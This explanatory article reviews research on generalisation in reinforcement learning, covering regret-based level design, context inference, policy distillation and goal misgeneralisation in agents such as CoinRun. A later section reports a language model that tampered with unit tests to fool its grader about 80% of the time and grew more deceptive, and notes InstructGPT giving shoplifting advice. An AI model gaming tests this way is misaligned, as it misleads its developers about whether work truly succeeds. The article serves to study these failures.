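Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, builds new levels. One network places the walls, the goal and the starting position. Two agents, the protagonist that the developer wants to train and an antagonist, then play the level several times. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. It rewards the level builder and the antagonist for raising this estimate and the protagonist for lowering it. If walls block off the goal, neither agent can reach it, so the builder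 gets no reward.

Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist's worst regret over all levels is as small as possible if no side can improve further and the builder and antagonist have jointly found their best response. In their tests on human-designed mazes, PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another called Maze in 18%, while agents trained with domain randomisation solved neither.

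### Why regret is hard to estimate

Computing regret requires the best possible return in every level, which developers generally don't know before training. PAIRED estimates regret by using the antagonist's return instead. When a maze is solvable but too hard for both the protagonist and the antagonist, the estimated regret is zero even though the true regret is positive.

Replay methods often estimate the regret of a level as the highest return so far minus the return the agent predicts. This estimate can be too high or too low. If the agent always solves a maze worth one point but predicts a return of only 0.6, the estimate is 0.4, although the true regret is 0. If the agent has never solved a maze, the estimate is 0, even if the true regret is 1.

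*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) used 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, to test how much such errors matter. The score based on the highest return rose slightly with the success rate and did not pick out the levels that the agent solved only sometimes, so training kept returning to levels the agent had already mastered. A second common score, the average of the agent's positive prediction errors, was only a little better. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent sees too little of its surroundings to predict its returns well. Training on regret worked where they could calculate it exactly.

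They replaced these scores with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This score is highest, at 0.25, for a level the agent solves half the time, and zero for levels it always or never solves. It outperformed the regret-based methods in all four of their test domains, but it only applies to tasks with a clear success or failure.

Training on the environments with the highest regret can fail even when regret is calculated exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal on opposite sides. The right turn earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns −1. The agent can do no better than guess, for an average of 0, so its regret stays at 1. Ordinary mazes in the same set give a reward of 0.9, so their regret can never exceed 0.9. An algorithm that always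 seeks the highest regret therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes and neglects mazes the agent could still learn from. The T-mazes violate Irpan and Song's rule that one policy should be optimal everywhere.

Prioritising hard levels can also make training less representative. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* found that environment design moved training away from the levels of interest and worsened performance on them. The paper's remedy is to generate new levels that stay close to the original distribution. Selecting levels by regret is therefore more useful when the developer is concerned about rare, difficult levels than when the test levels will resemble the training levels.

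### Preparing for the differences that remain

Developers can sometimes build what they know about a task into the method. If colour varies but has no bearing on the task, converting every image to greyscale removes that variation. A subtler example from the survey is IDAAC, which penalises the network if its internal representation reveals how much of the episode has passed. In Procgen, elapsed time is irrelevant to the best action, but an agent can use it to memorise its training levels.

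Without such knowledge, developers use regularisation instead, which favours simpler policies. Weight decay keeps the network's weights small. Dropout switches off random units during training, so the network can't depend on one combination of them. In experiments on CoinRun, several of these techniques helped individually, but combining them added little, which suggests that they partly address the same problem.

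A policy can also learn what to ignore by comparing several training contexts, as in the maze with changing wallpaper. If the lighting is the same in every context, training provides no evidence that lighting is irrelevant.

### Inferring the context during an episode

Ignoring a feature is the wrong approach when the best action depends on it, as it does for a robot on a slippery floor. The survey describes several methods that infer the context from recent experience, including one by Kumar and colleagues (2021) for moving robots from simulation to reality. They follow roughly the same steps:

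1. For each training episode, the simulator draws a context, such as a friction and a mass.
2. An inference network reads the last few observations and actions and estimates the context.
3. The policy chooses its action from the current observation and this estimate.
4. In a new environment, both networks stay fixed, but the estimate changes as evidence arrives.

Suppose a robot has to accelerate a frictionless cart of unknown mass at 3 metres per second squared. It pushes with 10 newtons and measures an acceleration of 2, so the mass must be 5 kilograms and the next push should be 15 newtons. During training, a network can learn to make this kind of inference from noisy data without being given the formula. The network isn't retrained during the test, so the test is still zero-shot. But the first push was wrong, and in some tasks even one wrong action is unacceptable.

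*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* extends this approach to an agent called DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined episodes. The simulator never reveals the true context. An added encoder summarises the recent history as a vector $z_t$, and training minimises the error in predicting the next observation:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left\| o_{t+1} - f(o_t, a_t, z_t) \right\|^2$$

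Since gravity affects where a ball goes next, a useful $z_t$ has to contain something about gravity.

In one task the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. It trained with gravity between 4.9 and 14.7 and string lengths between 0.15 and 0.45. The extrapolation tests extended gravity to 0.98 and 19.6, and string length to 0.03 and 0.6. Over ten random seeds, the best variant scored 0.372 when it received positions and speeds, and 0.273 when it received images. These scores were 87.9% and 96.4% higher than those of DreamerV3 with domain randomisation alone, but still far below the roughly 0.95 that the same variant scored inside the training range.

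On a walking task with less extreme tests, the gain was only 4% when the input was positions and speeds, and it came from a different variant. On the ball task, the encoder beat even agents that received the true gravity and string length, perhaps because those agents had overfitted to the training values. When the input was images of the walker, an agent that knew the true context did best.

The method assumes that the hidden context changes the dynamics but not the reward. Its theory also assumes that the dynamics vary smoothly with the context, that observations quickly become nearly independent as they get further apart, and that the agent explores enough to distinguish contexts. The theorem quantifies how much information $z_t$ contains about the context, but not how well the policy will use it.

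### Troubles peculiar to reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data, which change as it improves, whereas an image classifier usually trains on a fixed set of pictures. Early in training on CoinRun, an agent sees mostly the first obstacle, and later it sees the whole level. Its estimates of future reward, which it also uses as training targets, change too.

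Kirk et al. report that Igl et al. (2021) found that the shifting data in reinforcement learning leaves a network with features that generalise poorly, even when it scores as well in training as a network trained on steadier data. Their remedy is distillation, in which they periodically train a newly initialised network to reproduce the current policy's behaviour, then continue training with it instead of the old one. The new network learns from a more settled policy, so early training doesn't affect its features in the same way.

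Other methods in this family use separate networks to choose actions and to predict future reward, where agents often use one network for both. Details of a particular level may help to predict reward without helping to choose actions. Separating the networks lets the developer train the predictor for longer without pushing the policy to memorise such details.

In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) distil the trained policy only once, after training, but into many fresh networks, and average their outputs. They tested this on the robot arm they later used to study pessimism, again with four training positions around a circle. Over 20 seeds, the average test return was 0.78 with one network, 0.86 with ten and 0.98 with a hundred. The training return was 1.17 in every case.

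More training positions helped even more. A single network scored 0.39 with two positions, 0.78 with four and 1.11 with eight, so four extra positions were worth more than 99 extra networks. The theory suggests why. It limits the loss in test performance to a multiple of

$$\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of networks, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants for a given setting, and $\kappa$ measures how far a test position can be from the nearest training position. A hundred networks shrink the second term to a tenth but leave the first unchanged.

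The proof assumes that training and testing contexts differ by a symmetry, here rotation, that leaves the best action unchanged. It also assumes an optimal teacher and infinitely wide networks. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore ran a second test in a grid of four rooms that has no obvious symmetry of this kind. The original agent scored 0.74 on new levels. Ten networks distilled on a wider range of states from the same training levels did significantly better, but this required about 12% more steps in the environment. Distillation may therefore improve generalisation even without the symmetry, although the proof's guarantee may not hold in that case.

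### Extrapolation and the no-free-lunch argument

Standard algorithms can't be expected to extrapolate, so Kirk and colleagues call for assumptions suited to the particular change between training and testing. They doubt that one general-purpose algorithm could handle every kind of change, citing the no-free-lunch theorems of Wolpert and Macready (1997). These theorems show that any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, so an algorithm that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others.

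For generalisation, the argument shows the same thing as the two-button game, that some assumption has to connect training with testing. It doesn't show that the assumption must be narrow. An average over all possible problems gives worlds with arbitrary laws as much weight as worlds with stable physics, and most of those problems have no practical relevance. One method could therefore beat another on every task people care about and do worse only in worlds with arbitrary laws. A person doesn't have to write the assumption down either. For example, the survey includes agents that follow new instructions by drawing on the knowledge that pretrained language models gain from large amounts of text. Kirk and colleagues use the theorems as an analogy and don't prove a result about contextual MDPs.

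Despite these objections, a method's assumptions are still worth stating. Kirk and colleagues also want researchers to say where an assumption would do harm. For example, Chapman and colleagues' straight-line estimates would be dangerous near a threshold. A car's behaviour may change only slightly as a road gets wetter, until the tyres lose their grip, and researchers couldn't predict that from derivatives measured on a dry road.

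### Why the survey can't rank the methods

The survey's two large tables list each method by its approach and by the kind of variation its developers tested, but they contain no scores. Kirk and colleagues could not have ranked the methods meaningfully, because the original papers used different environments, training sets and baselines. Even two methods that both train separate policies on subsets of the levels and then combine them had never been compared directly.

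The tables are more useful for finding gaps in testing. Every data augmentation method appears under changes in observations, and only two also appear under changes in the starting state. Very few methods of any kind appear under changes in reward. An empty cell means the survey found no such test, so a developer can't conclude from it that the method would fail there.

The 2025 studies are no easier to compare. Chapman and colleagues let the agent observe the context, while the encoder for DreamerV3 had to infer it. Weltevrede and colleagues varied the position of an arm instead of its physics. A 96% improvement with the ball and cup and a rise from 0.78 to 0.98 with the arm therefore don't show which method a developer should choose. That would require running the methods on the same levels, with the same information about the context.

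## Goal misgeneralisation and safety in new situations

Kirk and colleagues argue that zero-shot generalisation can help with safety by reducing how often a policy must be audited. They expect that developers in high-stakes settings will verify a policy or examine its workings before relying on it, and that these checks will be expensive. A fixed policy that already works in new situations needs them only once, whereas one that keeps learning after deployment will probably need them again after every update.

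The checks only help if they cover the right faults. One fault is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing the wrong goal. The survey never discusses this. It explains that a policy may come to rely on features that change at test time, but treats the result only as a loss of performance. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated goal misgeneralisation experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They cite the survey's 2021 version as the review of the wider field and thank Kirk for comments on their drafts.

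### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the character starts on the left, and the only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels, then tested them with the coin in random places that the character could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

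They had apparently learned to go right. This is a proxy goal, meaning one that earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall to check that the agent wasn't heading for the wall itself. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time. Yet the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible, so it had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions.

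Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further. These agents had trained on a few levels like those in the test, so this experiment was not zero-shot.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different algorithm and spread the training coins over the rightmost 20% of the level. Their agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. In the survey's terms, this is extrapolation along an ordered feature, which Kirk and colleagues doubted standard algorithms could do. It was probably easier here because the agents could already run and jump, and a little variation in coin position was enough to make "go right" a poor strategy in training.

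The survey's contextual MDP can describe the original failure. Let each context be a pair $c = (\text{seed}, x)$, where $x$ is the position of the coin. In training, $x$ has only one value. The reward rule never changes, and the coin is visible, so a single policy can be optimal in every level, as Irpan and Song's principle requires. But a policy that goes right and a policy that goes to the coin earn the same return in training:

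$$J_{train}(\pi_{right}) = J_{train}(\pi_{coin}), \qquad J_{test}(\pi_{right}) < J_{test}(\pi_{coin})$$

The training return therefore does not favour the second policy, however many seeds the algorithm uses. Shah and colleagues drew their training levels from a pool of almost 100 million, and agents trained with the coin at the end of each level still ran past it when it was placed elsewhere.

Because the standard Procgen test changes only the seeds, an agent that just heads to the right can get an excellent score and a generalisation gap near zero. This is an inference, not a finding of these papers.

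### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

Moving the coin lowers the test score, but a single score can't distinguish between two kinds of failure. An agent that skilfully runs past the coin gets 0, and so does one that falls into the first pit. The second is a capability failure, in which the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal. This limitation of single scores is again an inference. The survey instead criticises them for giving too little information to choose between methods.

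The difference can matter a great deal. In a 3D game that Shah and colleagues describe, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at first. During training, a partner often leads the way, and the agent learns to follow. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which does little harm. They also gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed competently, collected repeated penalties and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its past rewards and so had the information to correct itself within the episode.

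Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test for the distinction. It compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. On the "agent" explanation, the behaviour aims at some reward function $R$. On the "device" explanation, it follows some fixed rule $d$ without aiming at anything. Each explanation averages over many candidates, with weights $\eta$ that express how plausible each candidate was beforehand:

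$$p_{agt}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{agt}(R), \qquad p_{dev}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{dev}(d)$$

A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its test reward is low and, on average, $p_{agt}(\tau)$ is greater than $p_{dev}(\tau)$. Langosco and colleagues computed both numbers in a small grid world. A policy that reliably walked to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere.

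The test is hard to use outside such small worlds because it requires a sensible weight for every possible goal, and the sums soon become too large to compute. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues instead had to propose a likely goal and check it against the agent's behaviour. The test also doesn't check whether the policy could have achieved the intended goal. Shah and colleagues add that condition. They count a model as capable of a task if a little extra tuning would make it do the task well, though they call this definition provisional.

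### When the revealing levels are rare

A developer who doesn't know the proxy can't deliberately vary the feature behind it, but a large training set may contain a few levels that expose it by chance. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied whether such levels are enough.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing, by a margin $m$, if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $m$ short of the best true return. Suppose a mouse is meant to find cheese but may instead learn to go to the top-left corner. A maze with cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing, while one with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing.

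Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing and returns scaled from 0 to 1. Training rarely finds the very best policy, so let $\varepsilon$ be the shortfall it tolerates, and let $J^*$ be the best possible average return on a set of levels. The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy that pursues the proxy optimally in deployment and for which

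$$J_{train}(\pi) \ge J^*_{train} - \varepsilon, \qquad J_{test}(\pi) < J^*_{test} - \beta m$$

In other words, training can accept a policy that does badly in deployment.

The second theorem concerns training that minimises the worst regret over all levels, where regret is the shortfall from the best return in a level. If the policy can observe which level it is in, the smallest possible worst regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that satisfies

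$$\max_c \text{regret}_c(\pi) \le \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad J_{test}(\pi) \ge J^*_{test} - \varepsilon$$

for any mixture of those levels, because an average regret can't exceed the largest one. If the level is partly hidden, the bound also has to allow for regret that no policy can avoid, as in the T-shaped mazes of Beukman and colleagues.

Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.02, and every deployment level is distinguishing by a margin of 0.8. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing on 99% of the training levels and at most 1 on the rest, so its average loss is at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it can still lose more than 0.8. A policy whose worst regret is at most 0.02 can't lose more than 0.02 in deployment.

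The first theorem proves only that the bad policy exists, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran experiments to see when training would find it. They used three maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Domain randomisation, which drew levels from this fixed mixture, needed these shares to avoid goal misgeneralisation:

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
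|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | about 10% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |

With 2% sufficient for a large improvement in CoinRun, there is evidently no single safe share.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a form of Prioritized Level Replay and a method called ACCEL, which makes small random edits to the levels it replays. These methods usually replayed distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the mixture. In Cheese in the Corner, all of the methods led to correct generalisation with 1% distinguishing levels, and some did with fewer. When the researchers supplied the exact best return for each level, ACCEL worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested.

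In the game Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it had to estimate regret. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense. The test levels had 10 keys and only 3 chests, and an agent that had learned to collect keys wasted time on keys it didn't need. ACCEL estimated regret using the best return so far in a level. In levels with few chests, the agent seldom got a high return by luck, so the estimate could be too low.

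The approach doesn't require the developer to know the proxy or identify the distinguishing levels, but training must be able to reach such levels and the reward must be correct in them. When the mixture contained no such levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. The reward requirement may also fail in practice, since a reward function can be wrong in the unusual cases that its designer didn't consider.

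Abdel Sadek and colleagues also repeat a warning from Ngo and colleagues (2024) that more robust capabilities could make outcomes worse if the goal is still wrong. This concern applies to many of the methods in the survey, because their developers judged them by return on benchmarks such as Procgen.

### Goals left over from earlier training

An agent's goals can also depend on what it trained on first. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Of the 108 agents, 12 trained on a single object and 96 trained on one object and then another.

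Brown and Young then placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used 276 pairs, with 100 episodes per pair, and included a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on. For most pairs, training never specified a correct choice, so the test measured preferences rather than errors. For each agent, they gave every object a score and modelled the choices as

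$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

When $A$ leads by one point, the agent picks it about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the data correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the held-out pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although training did not require this.

Agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first, even those the second lacked. If the objects shared a feature, agents came to value it more, and they learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the training order could significantly change an agent's final preferences.

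The survey's definition of a problem includes the set of training contexts but not their order. An auditor may therefore find that two policies that finished training on the same task behave differently in new situations because their earlier training differed.

Brown and Young also predicted preferences from training history alone, using a model with 57 parameters shared by 298 agents. The model worked on agents with two training stages even when they fitted it only to agents with one stage. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the overall variation. These results come from one kind of maze, one learning algorithm and one network design, with a single random seed for each agent.

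### A language model with a flawed grader

Companies also train language models in stages, often ending with reinforcement learning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a case where this last stage affected behaviour beyond the training task. A model from OpenAI's o3-mini family was trained on programming problems, and a grader rewarded code that passed a set of tests. The grader did not detect when the model tampered with the tests, and by the end of training the model was cheating about 80% of the time. A separate measure of deception involving tools also rose during training, but fell in a comparison model.

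The cheating comes from a faulty reward, not goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues use "goal misgeneralisation" only for cases where the feedback was correct but compatible with more than one goal. The CoinRun agent scores badly under its own reward rule when the coin moves, while the cheating model scores well under its grader. The rise in deception is harder to classify. Like the CoinRun failure, it appeared outside the training task, but it followed incorrect feedback, and a higher rate of deception isn't enough to tell what goal, if any, the model was pursuing.

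Shah and colleagues met a similar difficulty with InstructGPT, an earlier language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. They left open whether this was goal misgeneralisation. It could be, if the human raters had mostly rewarded helpful answers to harmless questions. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded harmful answers too.

A contextual MDP only partly fits the programming case. Each problem can be a context, the flawed grader can be the reward function, and the tasks that measure deception can be testing contexts. But the definition has no separate term for what the developers wanted. If the same grader marks new problems, a cheating policy can have a high test return and no generalisation gap. Regret-based training wouldn't help, because regret calculated from that grader would be low for a policy that cheats successfully. The definition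 also omits whatever the model learned from text before reinforcement learning began.

### Dangerous failures on familiar kinds of level

An agent can be dangerous even when it has the right goal and is tested on the same kind of levels it trained on. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, drew training and test levels from the same distribution. In their grid world, the agent had to reach a goal square and avoid lava. Running out of time was an acceptable failure, but entering the lava was a catastrophe. Even after training on 1,000 levels, an agent using a standard algorithm still entered the lava on some new levels. Averaging nine networks, or adding a classifier that blocked dangerous moves, significantly reduced these catastrophes.

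In a simplified CoinRun, averaging five agents did not help significantly. A jump can land in lava about five steps later, and the character can't change course in mid-air. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, suspects that combining the agents' choices also made the character's movements less coherent from step to step.

When Kenton and colleagues trained the five agents on only 10 levels, disagreement between their predictions of future reward still helped to forecast a catastrophe one step ahead, so it could serve as a signal to call for human help. It helped less when the agents trained on more levels or the warning had to come earlier. Disagreement may not help at all against goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues saw the same wrong goal across several random seeds, so if five agents have all learned to go right, their predictions may not disagree when they run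 past the coin.
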